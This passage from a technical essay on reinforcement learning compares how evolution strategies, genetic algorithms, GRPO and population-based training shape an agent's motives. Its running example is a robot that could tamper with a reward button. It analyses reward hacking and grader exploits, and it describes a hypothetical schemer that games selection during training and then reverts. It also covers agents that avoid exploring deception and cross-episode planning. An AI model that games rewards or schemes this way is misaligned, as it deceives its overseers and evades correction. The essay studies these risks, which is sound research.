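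Robustness could count against reward-seeking. Suppose jamming the button gives a return of 10, but only if one of the robot's parameters is within 0.01 of the right value. At slightly different values, the robot fumbles and gets a return of 0, and at values further away it tidies up for a return of 5. With σ = 0.02, the noise that Lehman and colleagues used for ES, only 38% of the copies of a robot centred on the right value jam the button. The copies' average return is 3.8, so J_σ is higher where the robot tidies, although J is highest where it jams the button. With σ = 0.002, nearly every copy jams the button, so J_σ is higher there than where the robot tidies.

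Wanting presses might be the robust motive, and tidying might need precise parameters. Lehman and colleagues leave open whether networks that tolerate parameter noise also cope better with other disturbances, so we can't yet tell which motives this pressure would favour.

Wide noise also lets ES respond to rewards a short distance away. In another artificial landscape, a stretch with no reward separated the starting point from higher scores. ES crossed it when some copies landed on the far side, and stayed where it was in a control landscape with no reward beyond the edge. An ordinary gradient method with momentum also crossed the gap, but it ran over the edge in the control too. Pope had allowed that a method other than policy gradients might look ahead, and ES does so in a limited sense, over a distance set by σ.

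### Policy gradients that follow no gradient

ES departs from ∇J because of its noise, but many policy gradient programs depart from it too. They usually multiply a reward that arrives k steps after an action by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is below 1. This makes learning easier, because the effect of an action on distant rewards is hard to estimate. To follow the gradient of the discounted return, the program also has to multiply the update for the action at step t by γ^t, but many programs leave that factor out.

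Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. We can restate their example with our robot. It enters the room with probability p1, which θ1 controls, and once inside it presses the button with probability p2, which θ2 controls. Only a press pays, and it pays 1. The average update is:

```
push on θ1 = γ · p1(1 − p1) · p2
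push on θ2 = p1 · p2(1 − p2)
```

These can be the slopes of a single function only if raising θ2 changes the slope along θ1 by as much as raising θ1 changes the slope along θ2. Here one change is γ times the other, so no function has these slopes unless γ is 1.

This can produce a bad policy, as in an extreme example with γ = 0 where one parameter controls every decision. One action gains 2 at the first decision and loses 4 at the second, but brings another 200 later. The update leaves out the 200 and adds up the immediate effects, so the agent learns to avoid the action. Its undiscounted return falls towards −99, whereas always taking the action would give 99. The agent also gets the worst possible discounted return, which with γ = 0 is just the first reward.

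Nobody would choose γ = 0 for a task like this, and Nota and Thomas say the failure doesn't occur in every environment. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. Still, leaving out the factor is widespread. Nota and Thomas reviewed the policy gradient methods in a popular software library, including PPO, and found that only one of the eight corresponding papers acknowledged the omission.

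In this respect, ES tracks the total return more closely, because it scores complete episodes without discounting. This gives some support to the idea that ES aims training at the score more directly. But the difference comes from discounting, which an engineer can remove from a policy gradient method by setting γ to 1.

### Ranks and normalized scores

A genetic algorithm that keeps the top 20 of a thousand robots uses only the ranking of their returns. Suppose tidy robots always earn 100, and robots that game the button always earn 101. Once 20 robots game the button, they become the only parents, so every robot in the next generation games it too, unless mutation changes its behavior. A steady 1% advantage therefore has the same effect as a hundredfold one. In the one-parameter example, by contrast, lowering the return for a press from 2 to 1.01 reduces the policy gradient from 0.018 to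 0.00018.

Luck weakens this effect. Suppose each robot gets one episode, and a group starts as 1% of the population. If returns vary by about 10 points from one episode to the next, the group needs about 20 generations to reach half the population. If they vary by about 100 points, it needs about 190. These figures ignore mutation and the chance that the group dies out early. Under the genetic algorithm, the group's growth rate depends on the size of its advantage compared with the variation from luck, not compared with the return.

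Salimans and colleagues also use ranks to limit the influence of outliers and make ES less likely to get stuck early in training. As a result, their practical algorithm doesn't follow the gradient of J exactly, even with a very small σ.

Ranking discards the size of an advantage but can preserve the direction of the gradient. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, studied searches that evaluate each mutation separately and greedily keep the best. They proved that on a smooth landscape, with infinitely many mutations and tiny steps, such a search moves in the same direction as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way of training networks on small batches of examples. They include the genetic algorithm from Such and colleagues in this class, although that algorithm keeps 20 parents and their proof covers keeping only the best mutation.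 The class excludes ES and genetic algorithms that recombine parents, because those combine information from several mutations.

Practical searches are far from this limit. By their formula for random directions, fewer than one mutation in 10^30 comes within 30 degrees of the gradient of a network with 100 parameters. Kucharavy and colleagues reply that a large network can improve in many directions, and a search needs to find only one. They trained a network of 9,854 parameters to recognize handwritten digits, trying 20 mutations at each step, and it passed 60% accuracy after 800 steps. This is far better than guessing and shows that a greedy search can learn, but it doesn't show that the search follows the same path as SGD.

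GRPO also changes how much a small advantage counts, because of the way it normalizes scores within a group of answers:

```
normalized score = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose seven of eight answers score 1.00, and one answer exploits a flaw in the grader and scores 1.01. The exploit's normalized score is 2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. These normalized scores would be the same if the exploit had scored 2.00. In practice, GRPO adds a small constant to the denominator, but this matters only when the differences between scores are tiny. In the one-parameter example with very large groups, the push towards pressing becomes the square root of p(1 − p), about 0.13, whether the reward for a press is 2 or 1.01.

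This changes only the size of the step on a single prompt, but across many prompts it can also change the direction, because a consistent 1% gap on one prompt counts as much as a consistent 100% gap on another. The small gaps between reward and task that Finnveden describes could therefore have a large influence under GRPO, even though it is a policy-gradient method.

The version of ES in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* uses the same formula, but applies it to one score per model copy over a batch of prompts. This can enlarge or shrink the whole update without giving extra weight to prompts with small gaps. In this respect, GRPO is closer to the genetic algorithm than ES is.

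### How far and in what directions the parameters move

Two methods can have the same gradient on average and still produce very different networks, because each update only estimates that gradient. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* compared ES and GRPO by training a language model with about four billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no reading questions. When each task had its own model, the two methods reached similar accuracy. On the puzzles, ES went from 20.5% to 75.1% after 100 updates, and GRPO reached 74.5%.

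In a second experiment, the model learned the four tasks one after another. Throughout the sequence, ES moved the parameters 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO, and the two methods moved them in directions almost at right angles. Yet when the researchers mixed the two final sets of parameters in various proportions, accuracy never dropped sharply, so no region of bad policies separated the solutions.

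The paper explains this as a random walk. Most directions in such a large parameter space hardly affect the task, so nothing corrects the noise that ES adds along them. If no direction mattered at all, the expected squared distance from the start would be:

```
(step size)² × number of updates × number of parameters / number of copies
```

With a step size of 0.00075, 100 updates, 4.02 billion parameters and 30 copies, this gives a distance of about 87. The measured distance was 87.3, so nearly all of the movement was sampling noise. The small useful component was still enough to learn the task.

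The noise can be harmful. Over the four tasks, the ES model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO's rose to 78.3%. But on an instruction-following test, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. These results come from one model and one random seed.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also found more forgetting under ES, in smaller models, and linked it to larger and less concentrated updates. But *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cautions that nobody has shown that distance in parameter space, or the change in a model's outputs, predicts forgetting in general, let alone causes it.

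Random drift doesn't tend to make a model want reward in particular, but it could weaken habits that training never tests, such as leaving an unguarded button alone. If an ES model started pressing the button for this reason, selection on return wouldn't explain it, and the same drift might just as easily make another model ignore the button.

### Whether the optimizer or the architecture decides

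When several solutions earn the same return, either something about the training method other than the gradient determines which one is found, or the network's architecture makes some of them much easier to find with any method.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this on small classification tasks, such as sorting images into two groups. For each set-up, they trained between ten thousand and a million networks until each one classified every training example correctly, and recorded how often each set of labels for a separate test set came up. They then estimated how often the same labels would come up among networks with random parameters that also fitted the training set. The two frequencies matched closely across several architectures and variants of SGD.

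Most ways of labelling the test examples were extremely unlikely in random networks, and SGD almost never found them either. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the solution a network reaches depends mainly on its architecture, with a smaller but measurable effect from the optimizer. They didn't test ES or genetic algorithms.

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues went further and trained networks without gradients. One of their methods guessed random parameters until it found a set that classified every training example correctly. The resulting networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained with SGD. Guessing is practical only with very few training examples, so these results may not hold for large tasks.

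Madhow and Wang (2026) gave a theoretical explanation in *Deep lifts*. They considered choosing at random among all the settings of a large network that fit the training data. If a much smaller network could explain the data, there are a great many ways to build it inside the large one. These settings vastly outnumber those that fit the training data but fail on new cases, so a random choice will probably generalize once there are enough examples. This still holds when some training labels are wrong, though the guarantee is weaker.

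The training method can matter as well as the architecture. In matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network, there is a proof that random guessing generalizes worse as the network gets wider, and that gradient descent can do better. There is also evidence from reinforcement learning. Lehman and colleagues compared humanoid networks trained by different methods and found that they walked equally well but differed in robustness. Salimans and colleagues saw humanoids trained with ES walk sideways or backwards, which they never saw with TRPO.

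The classification studies also leave out much of what makes reinforcement learning difficult. They gave every method the same fixed examples, whereas a robot's behaviour determines which situations it learns from. They also started from random parameters rather than a pretrained model.

If the results did carry over to a randomly initialized robot, its motive would depend mainly on how many of the parameter settings that earn the same return make it want button presses, and how many make it want the trash put away. A motive with a simpler implementation would probably have more settings, so REINFORCE and ES would both tend to find it. The simplicity of a sentence is a poor guide to what is simple for a network that sees the room through a camera, so "get presses" may not be the simpler motive even though it looks simpler in words.

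## Random actions and random parameters: which strategies training can discover

REINFORCE and evolution strategies (ES) push a policy in the same direction on average if the parameter noise is small, but a training program uses a finite sample of episodes. If no robot reached the button in those episodes, the reward for reaching it has no effect on the update. Two methods with the same expected gradient can therefore discover different strategies.

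Pope's reply to Wei Dai depends on this point. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Sourbut allowed only one exception, which was generalization. For example, a robot that learns to open drawers to find trash bags may also become more likely to open the drawer that holds a key to the button. Sourbut noted that unlimited exploration would remove the problem, and that simulators come close to allowing it because engineers can reset them and try something else.

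### One random draw per action or per episode

Policy gradient methods usually sample each action separately, so the robot may turn left at the sofa one time and right the next. Salimans and colleagues note that such policies often start out jittering in place for a long time. ES and genetic algorithms keep one change to the parameters for a whole episode, so the score reflects how well a consistent way of behaving works.

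*Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues, 2017) compared random actions with random parameters on a chain of states. The agent starts next to the left end, which gives a reward of 0.001, while the far right end gives a reward of 1. An agent that mostly followed its current best guess but sometimes acted at random failed completely on moderately long chains. An agent with parameter noise solved them, because a single change to its parameters could make it keep going right until it reached the end.

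Plappert and colleagues warn that this test suits parameter noise unusually well because the right action is the same in every state. They expect parameter noise to do less well when each state needs a different action. On two simulated control tasks with rare rewards, only parameter noise led to a successful policy, but on a harder task every kind of noise failed. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, Salimans and colleagues found that random actions occasionally reach the first key, while a random network is very unlikely to.

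Parameter noise can be used without an evolutionary method. Plappert and colleagues added it to TRPO, a policy-gradient method, and to two methods that learn to estimate future reward. One of those two, with parameter noise, beat evolution strategies on 15 of 21 Atari games using 25 times less data. So although Turner limits his claim to policy-gradient methods, that doesn't determine whether the agent explores through random actions or random parameters. Most implementations use random actions.

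*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out another advantage of parameter noise, which is that some policy can always reproduce any behaviour it finds. With random actions, the network may be unable to repeat a successful sequence.

### Five steps to the button

Suppose the button is behind a locked panel, and the robot has to cross the room, open a drawer, take a key, unlock the panel and press the button. It takes each step with probability 0.05 (a number invented for illustration) and gets no extra reward unless it completes all five. If the program draws each action independently, the chance that the robot presses the button in an episode is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

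Suppose the program now adds parameter noise at the start of each episode. The noise shifts the robot's preference for each step by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1 on the logistic scale. An upward shift of one standard deviation raises a step's probability from 5% to 13%, and one of three standard deviations raises it to 51%. The robot still samples its actions from these new probabilities.

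| What the program varies | Chance of a press per episode | Average wait for a press |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.0000003 | 3.2 million episodes |
| Parameters, with a separate shift for each step | 0.000002 | 490,000 episodes |
| Parameters, with one shift shared by all five steps | 0.0003 | 3,400 episodes |

Parameter noise makes the press about 900 times more frequent when one change affects all five steps, but only six or seven times more frequent when each step needs its own lucky change. Most of the advantage therefore depends on the network having something like a general tendency toward the button, which a single change can strengthen. A randomly initialized network may have no such tendency. A pretrained language model already has a concept of reward, so a single change that affects every step is more plausible there, but this example doesn't show that one exists.

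The methods also treat a rare success differently. REINFORCE makes the five actions a little more likely. A genetic algorithm keeps the successful robot's parameters whole, provided that robot is selected. ES moves only about 9% of the way towards the successful copy if there are 30 copies, the other 29 all score the same, scores are normalized, and the step size is half the noise scale (the ratio used in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*).

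### Searching in billions of dimensions

Even if a useful direction exists, random noise hardly ever points along it. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the total length of the noise is about 84,000 times its typical length along any one direction. A copy that became slightly more likely to press the button would also have changed in many other ways, and noise strong enough to make it press the button might leave it unable to walk.

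*Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) derives upper bounds on how many samples each kind of search needs. For parameter noise, the bound grows with the square of the number of parameters and doesn't depend on episode length. For action noise, it grows with the fourth power of episode length and doesn't depend on the number of parameters. The bounds therefore favour parameter noise for long tasks and action noise for large networks, though either method can need far fewer samples than its upper bound.

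ES works much better on language models. Earlier researchers used 10,000 or more copies to train networks with millions of parameters or fewer, whereas *Evolution Strategies at Scale* used 30 copies to train models with billions. If so few copies are enough because many small changes to a pretrained model's parameters are useful, then a change towards reward-seeking might be easy to find too.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, argue that useful changes to a pretrained model's parameters are common. They added random noise to models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and found that larger models had a higher share of noisy copies that beat the original on a task. A change that helped with one task tended to hurt others. They also tested 5,000 random copies, kept the best 50 and had them vote on each answer. With equal computation for training, this mostly matched or beat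 PPO, GRPO and ES, though running 50 copies takes more computation per answer. They conclude that the choice of search method matters little when the pretrained model is strong.

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains but doubt the explanation. They left a model's parameters unchanged and gave each possible piece of text a random bonus or penalty that was the same for every question. After selection and voting, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when they added noise to all the parameters. For strong models, ordinary random sampling with voting did about as well as parameter noise. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from voting on varied answers. Dufour and colleagues conclude that the results don't require specialists near the pretrained parameters,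 though such specialists may still exist.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It describes a search that tried 300 noisy copies of each of 18 models and retested the 20 best on new arithmetic word problems. The search found real improvements in 12 of the models, but on average only a fifth of the selected copies still beat the original. All of these experiments measured accuracy on tasks, so they don't show how many random changes would make a model tamper with its reward.

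ES may not need any copy to score better than the original model. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 copies per update. Partway through training, every copy scored worse than the model it came from, yet the model kept improving. The noise damaged all the copies by a similar amount, but those that had also moved slightly in a useful direction lost less. Averaging the noise, weighted by score, preserved the useful part and cancelled some of the rest. Dailey and colleagues estimate that the model moved about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit in a useful direction.

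Smaller noise produced more copies that beat the original, but the model learned more slowly, because small irregularities in the scores hid the differences between directions. Taking a small step towards the best of the 30 copies also worked, but less well than averaging all of them. So in this setting ES learns by adding up many slight differences in score, much as a gradient method would, rather than by observing one copy carry out a good strategy. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that if the noise shrinks fast enough as the number of parameters grows, ES follows the ordinary gradient even for many objectives with sudden jumps.

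The locked panel is therefore hard for ES as well. A copy that takes four of the five steps scores no better than one that takes none, so there are no slight differences to add up. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study a related problem, in which two copies graded only right or wrong get equal scores and so give ES nothing to learn from. They find that the problem depends on how engineers design and normalize the reward, and that it can make very small populations fail unnecessarily. But no normalization can help when no copy has reached the button, because every copy then has the same score.

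Training can discover many ways of gaming a reward gradually, without finding a complete strategy by luck. If a grader gives slightly more credit to more flattering answers, noise in either actions or parameters will produce some of those answers for training to reinforce. Finnveden's small gaps between reward and task are mostly like this. The choice between action and parameter noise matters much more for strategies that earn no reward until they are complete, and tampering with a well-protected reward mechanism is often one of those.

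The methods may also differ in which rare strategies survive training. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, compared language models trained with ES and with policy gradients on mathematics. Both methods made a single answer more likely to be correct. But with enough attempts per problem, the policy-gradient models sometimes solved fewer problems than the original model, while the ES models stayed ahead of it at every number tested, up to 128. Hayes and colleagues think policy gradients concentrate probability on the answers they reward and squeeze out rare ones, including correct ones. (Some of them helped develop the ES method they tested.)

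This suggests that policy gradients could make an untried route to the button even less likely as the robot settles into tidying. ES might leave the route available for longer, but the robot wouldn't necessarily try it during ES training, since each copy in Dailey and colleagues' language-model experiments always gave its most probable answer.

### Refusing to press

So far the robot has been indifferent to being changed. Turner expects a capable robot to leave the button alone because pressing it would change what the robot wants. His raspberry-seeking agent avoided the blueberry for a similar reason. He thinks the same reasoning applies to most things an agent might value, and explains why people usually don't seek to stimulate their reward circuits directly.

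Daniel Filan, another commenter, described a version that Turner accepted as plausible. In it, training rewards an agent for human approval, and the agent first becomes honest and helpful. Later it realizes that tricking people would also earn approval. It then avoids any action close to deception, so that training never reinforces deception. As with the robot and the locked panel, this works partly because the agent's usual actions are far from the one that training would reinforce. Richard Ngo, also in the comments, thought an agent could end up with goals other than reward even if it never deliberately avoided anything, because training stopped before the agent had explored enough.

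The argument works best for on-policy training, in which the program learns only from actions that the current policy takes. The agent's choices then largely determine what the program can reinforce. But the policy only sets probabilities, and the program samples the action from them. Suppose the button is in the open, a press earns 2 and tidying earns 1, and the robot initially presses by chance once in a million episodes. With a step size of 0.1 and a baseline of 1, pressing would take about 10 million episodes to become as likely as tidying. If the robot initially pressed a tenth as often, this would take about ten times longer. Whether refusal delays the change long enough therefore depends on how close the initial probability of pressing is to zero.

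Filan himself doubted the story. He argued that in a complicated environment, training should reinforce the habit of trying new things in case they turn out well, and that this would push the agent towards manipulating people in subtle ways. He compared this to reading about so many social tricks that you become a bit of a scammer, even though you like people. Turner replied that you would learn to try new things only when they don't threaten your values, because noticing that your values have changed for the worse is probably unpleasant. He said this was why he is curious about mathematics and not about a life of crime, but he wasn't very confident that the same reasoning applies to AI.

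I think Filan's argument is stronger for plain policy gradients. A person's brain may penalize them for noticing a change in their values, but the robot's training program rewards only button presses, so it reinforces any experiment that leads to one. The more selective curiosity Turner describes would need another source of negative feedback, or would have to develop from bad experiences that actually reduced reward.

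Designers can also make some of the agent's actions random. If they replace 10% of the robot's actions with a random pick from ten possibilities, each possibility comes up at least 1% of the time, even if the robot would otherwise avoid it. When the button is within reach, the robot will press it about once in every hundred opportunities. When the button is behind the locked panel and pressing it takes five unwanted steps in a row, random actions would complete all five about once in 10 billion tries. Turner's advice to keep the button away from the robot until it understands the consequences doesn't prevent random presses once the button is within reach, because the random actions continue after the robot understands.

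### When the variation comes from outside the agent

Turner's argument and Filan's objection are about a single agent in training. Extending them to a population is an inference from how the algorithms work, not an experimental result.

In a genetic algorithm, a robot's refusal to press doesn't prevent random changes from producing another robot that does. If pressing earns more than tidying, the program copies that robot and discards the ones that refuse, even though they protected their own parameters. This seems to me a real weakness in the value-protection argument outside policy gradients, because no robot can control what the others try.

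Under ES, the agent whose values are at stake makes no choices at all, because the basic program scores only noisy copies and never runs the central policy itself. If noise weakens one copy's refusal and the copy presses, the update moves the central policy towards that copy. Population-based training falls between ES and policy gradients. It doesn't add noise to the parameters, so each learner can refuse as it would under policy gradients, but if one slips often enough to learn to press, the program may overwrite the others with that learner's parameters.

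None of this happens if no member presses. In the five-step example, a genetic algorithm with a thousand robots per generation would produce a press about every three or four generations if one change shifted all five steps, but only about every 490 generations if each step needed its own change. A strong refusal shared by the whole population would lengthen both waits. It might also survive most random changes, especially if all the robots start from the same pretrained model. Commenters on *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies* disagree about whether parameter noise would tend to miss reward hacking. One suggested that reward hacking might occupy too narrow a region of parameter space for noisy copies to hit reliably. Another saw no reason for it to be more fragile than other strategies, since a network has no natural category of "reward hacking".

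A genetic algorithm also changes what a robot should do to protect its values. Pressing the button gives the robot more offspring without updating the robot itself. A robot that cared about trash and understood this would have a reason to press, because if it refused, the next generation would come from robots that care about something else. It would press throughout training and go back to tidying once selection stopped, like the schemer in the behavioral selection model. Selection in a population can therefore remove the refusal that Turner describes while the robot still wants the trash put away.

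## How much of the future each algorithm gives credit for

Selecting among whole learners can also change how far ahead training gives credit. Suppose the robot can end its day by moving the bin next to the sofa, which means one fewer button press that day and three more the next. If the training program counts each day separately, REINFORCE makes moving the bin less likely. If the program instead compares robots by their total presses over a week, the robots that move the bin score higher.

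*Scheming AIs* (2023) defines an episode as the stretch of time that training directly pressures a model to optimize. Robots that compete on weekly totals therefore have week-long episodes, even if their engineers call each day's work an episode. The paper also warns against assuming that a model that wants the reward it is trained to pursue must want reward for all time.

Within an episode, a discount factor γ of 0 gives an action credit only for the reward at the same step. Engineers may want this, as in *MONA* (2025), which scores each step on its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later. Training then doesn't favor long plans that the overseer can't follow, because those plans earn no extra approval.

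An outer loop that copies the best learners can restore the longer horizon. In an example from *Non-myopia stories*, 100 AIs train in parallel, and each gets reward every day for the stamps it collected that day. Each AI gets a gradient update every 10 days, and every 50 days the outer loop replaces the worst 50 with copies of the best 50. The gradient updates reinforce only behavior that raises the same day's count, but an AI that spends Monday arranging Tuesday's deliveries is more likely to be among the 50 that get copied.

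This works only if the effects of Monday's work reach the same collector on Tuesday. If a simulator resets the room every night, moving the bin earns no credit under any algorithm. Basic evolution strategies and genetic algorithms score each policy over an episode that starts fresh, so they give no more credit across episodes than REINFORCE does. A genetic algorithm would give credit across episodes if each robot's offspring inherited its room, because a robot that arranged the room well would then have more successful descendants.

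### A prisoner's dilemma against the previous move

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether an outer loop has this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They worried that systems would improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. For example, a news site's recommender could predict clicks more accurately by driving away readers who are hard to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as if the incentive weren't there, and they built small "unit tests" to find out which training methods keep it hidden.

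In their reinforcement learning test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected | −1 | −1/2 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The engineers want a short-sighted agent, so an agent passes the test if it defects, and fails if it mostly cooperates.

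The policy has a single parameter, which sets the probability p of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it using REINFORCE with γ = 0, and it almost never learned to cooperate, because the average update pushes it towards defecting with strength p(1 − p)/2. The previous move also affects the reward, but that effect cancels out on average because the move had already been made.

This short-sightedness comes from setting γ to 0. With γ = 1, REINFORCE would also count the loss of 1 at the next step and push just as hard towards cooperating.

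Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT) without changing the inner training. Every T steps, PBT replaced the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and varied the learning rates. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated. The researchers had expected shorter intervals and larger populations to increase cooperation, because shorter intervals give PBT more opportunities to select, and a larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for PBT to copy.

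This happened even though PBT scored each learner only on its reward at the last step of the interval, because that reward depends partly on the learner's previous move. A learner with a steady p averages −p/2 at any step, so learners that defect less tend to rank higher. REINFORCE favors moves that raise the reward given what has already happened, while PBT compares learners whose rewards also reflect their own earlier moves.

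This can work even when T is 1. Krueger and colleagues describe five learners that all cooperate and earn 0, until one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, so PBT copies it over one of the others. At the next step, the original defector earns −1/2 because it defected last time, while its copy earns 1/2. If we continue the example without further policy changes, both defectors earn −1/2 at the following step. PBT then replaces them with cooperators, one at a time, until all five learners cooperate again.

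To find out whether PBT itself was responsible, Krueger and colleagues replaced it with an outer loop of REINFORCE, which adjusted the parameters to raise the total reward over the last T steps. The learners again cooperated more, but only when T was above 1. So the effect doesn't require an algorithm that copies whole policies, and a policy gradient can also produce it if it sums reward over enough steps.

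### Why Q-learning sometimes cooperated

Some agents cooperated without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested a Q-learning agent, again with γ = 0. The agent kept an average of the rewards that had followed each move and usually chose the move with the higher average, but acted at random 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time. Among the five runs shown in detail, the agents that learned to cooperate did so about 80–90% of the time.

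The averages mix the effects of the current move and the previous one. An agent that mostly defects makes most of its defections after other defections. If it defects 95% of the time, defecting earns −0.45 on average and cooperating earns −0.95. Krueger and colleagues measured averages of about −0.45 and −0.92 in the agents that defected.

In the agents that cooperated, both averages stayed near −0.07. A rare defection during a run of cooperation earns 1/2 and raises the average for defecting. But if the agent then defects repeatedly, it earns −1/2 each time, and that average falls again. The two averages can therefore stay close for a long time, and some agents were still cooperating after 50,000 steps.

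These failures occurred only when each agent started with a false memory of defecting twice in a row and earning −1/2, and with its first "previous move" set to cooperation. Otherwise, Q-learning always learned to defect. So γ = 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour under every algorithm, but we can infer little from this about how often Q-learning would fail in ordinary use.

### Moving learners between environments

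Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit.

We can work out the effect on selection from the payoffs. Suppose a share q of the learners cooperate:

| | Cooperator's average reward | Defector's average reward |
|---|---|---|
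| Each learner stays in its own environment | 0 | −1/2 |
| Learners swap environments | q − 1 | q − 1/2 |

Swapping turns the cooperators' advantage of 1/2 into a disadvantage of 1/2, whatever the share of cooperators. In the experiments, it reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with T = 1, which still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. With swapping, none of the Q-learning agents learned to cooperate most of the time.

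A prediction task gave similar results. The learner guessed two random numbers that both averaged 0, so the best guess for each was 0. But if it guessed above 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly 0 in the next round. That guess adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the next round easier. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent didn't make this trade, while those trained with PBT in large populations often did. Context swapping again removed most of the effect.

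It didn't help in a larger simulation of a news site, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Recommending an article to one type of reader made those readers more interested in similar articles and changed how likely they were to return. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 small networks to predict clicks. In half of the comparison, PBT copied the most accurate networks every 10 steps, without tuning any settings.

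Over 20 trials, the networks with PBT became accurate sooner. They also changed readers' interests faster and by more, and the mix of readers changed faster. This was partly because they were more accurate, but at the same level of accuracy, PBT also caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. Context swapping had little effect on these changes. Without PBT, it mainly made learning harder, because the sites had drifted apart and a network that moved to a new one had readers with different interests.

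The news site is a crude model, as Krueger and colleagues say, and its readers change by design, but it does show the effect in networks with more than one parameter. Their result is also a warning for methods like *MONA*, because engineers who limit the horizon of the inner training could lengthen it again by using PBT to tune the settings. *Non-myopia stories* adds that engineers who compare training runs and keep the best settings are a kind of outer loop, though perhaps too weak to have this effect.

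### An outer loop has a horizon too

PBT gives credit beyond a single step or episode, but not for everything a learner will ever do. Suppose a robot spends a day sorting the cupboards, and as a result makes ten fewer presses that day and one extra press on every later day. If PBT compares total presses after 5 days, the robot is 6 behind and may be replaced. After 20 days, it is 9 ahead.

*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger et al., 2025) studies this problem in PPO agents that control simulated bodies. It argues that the time between copying steps sets PBT's horizon. Lowering an agent's learning rate often improves its score quickly but makes it less likely to find a better strategy later. Frequent copying therefore spreads low learning rates and fills the population with similar agents, and PBT can eventually fall behind a random search over settings. The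 paper reports better long-term results from four groups of eight agents that copied at different intervals, the longest 50 times the shortest.

This seems to conflict with Krueger and colleagues' finding that shorter intervals made PBT learners more far-sighted. But in their prisoner's dilemma, the benefit of cooperating arrives just one step later, so frequent copying loses almost none of it and gives PBT more chances to select for cooperation. For the robot and its cupboards, frequent copying would remove the investment before it produced any benefit.

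The period that the score covers also matters. If PBT compared robots only on the latest day's presses, the cupboard-sorting robot would be ahead from the second day. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) instead gave a population scores averaged over several recent episodes. So we can't tell which future effects a program will favour just from knowing that it uses PBT.

### A fault in the score or in what the system learned

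Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, distinguishes two ways an agent might come to care about later episodes. If engineers use PBT and it rewards performance across episodes, the agent cares about later episodes because of what they scored, which he calls a failure of outer alignment. If the agent comes to care about them under ordinary training without PBT, the score didn't reward this, and the fault is in what the system learned. He calls this a failure of inner alignment.

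Hubinger considers the inner failure quite plausible, because an agent that cares about all future episodes may be simpler than one that stops caring at a boundary. *Non-myopia stories* gives the example that "maximize stamps until 11:59 pm today" has to specify an end time, while "maximize stamps indefinitely" does not. But a goal that is shorter to state in English isn't necessarily simpler for a network.

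One objection is that gradient descent should remove this concern by gradually shortening the agent's planning horizon. Hubinger answers that the discount factor applies within an episode, and ordinary training has no separate discount between episodes for the agent to learn. In a real room where today's actions affect tomorrow, he thinks an agent would naturally keep planning past the end of an episode.

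The disagreement depends partly on whether planning ahead reduces today's reward. If moving the bin means one fewer press today, a daily policy gradient pushes against moving it, just as REINFORCE pushed towards defection. If moving the bin loses no presses today, that pressure disappears, and a concern for tomorrow can survive. In the main test by Krueger and colleagues, cooperating always reduced the immediate reward, so REINFORCE's good result doesn't rule out Hubinger's inner failure.

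### Agents whose actions somebody overrides

Credit can also depend on whether an algorithm counts the effects of human intervention. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen action may differ from the action that takes place. For example, a supervisor might stop a robot's arm, or a motor might be damaged. In the paper's model, the chance that an action is carried out can depend on the whole policy, which allows for a supervisor who inspects or simulates the policy before letting it act.

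They compared three objectives that give the same best policy when nobody interferes. Black-box reward maximization chooses the policy with the highest return, overrides included. The other two are equations named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. They work out the value of an action from its immediate reward and the value of the next action:

```
Q-learning:       reward + γ × value of the best next action
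Virtual Sarsa:    reward + γ × value of the next action the policy chooses
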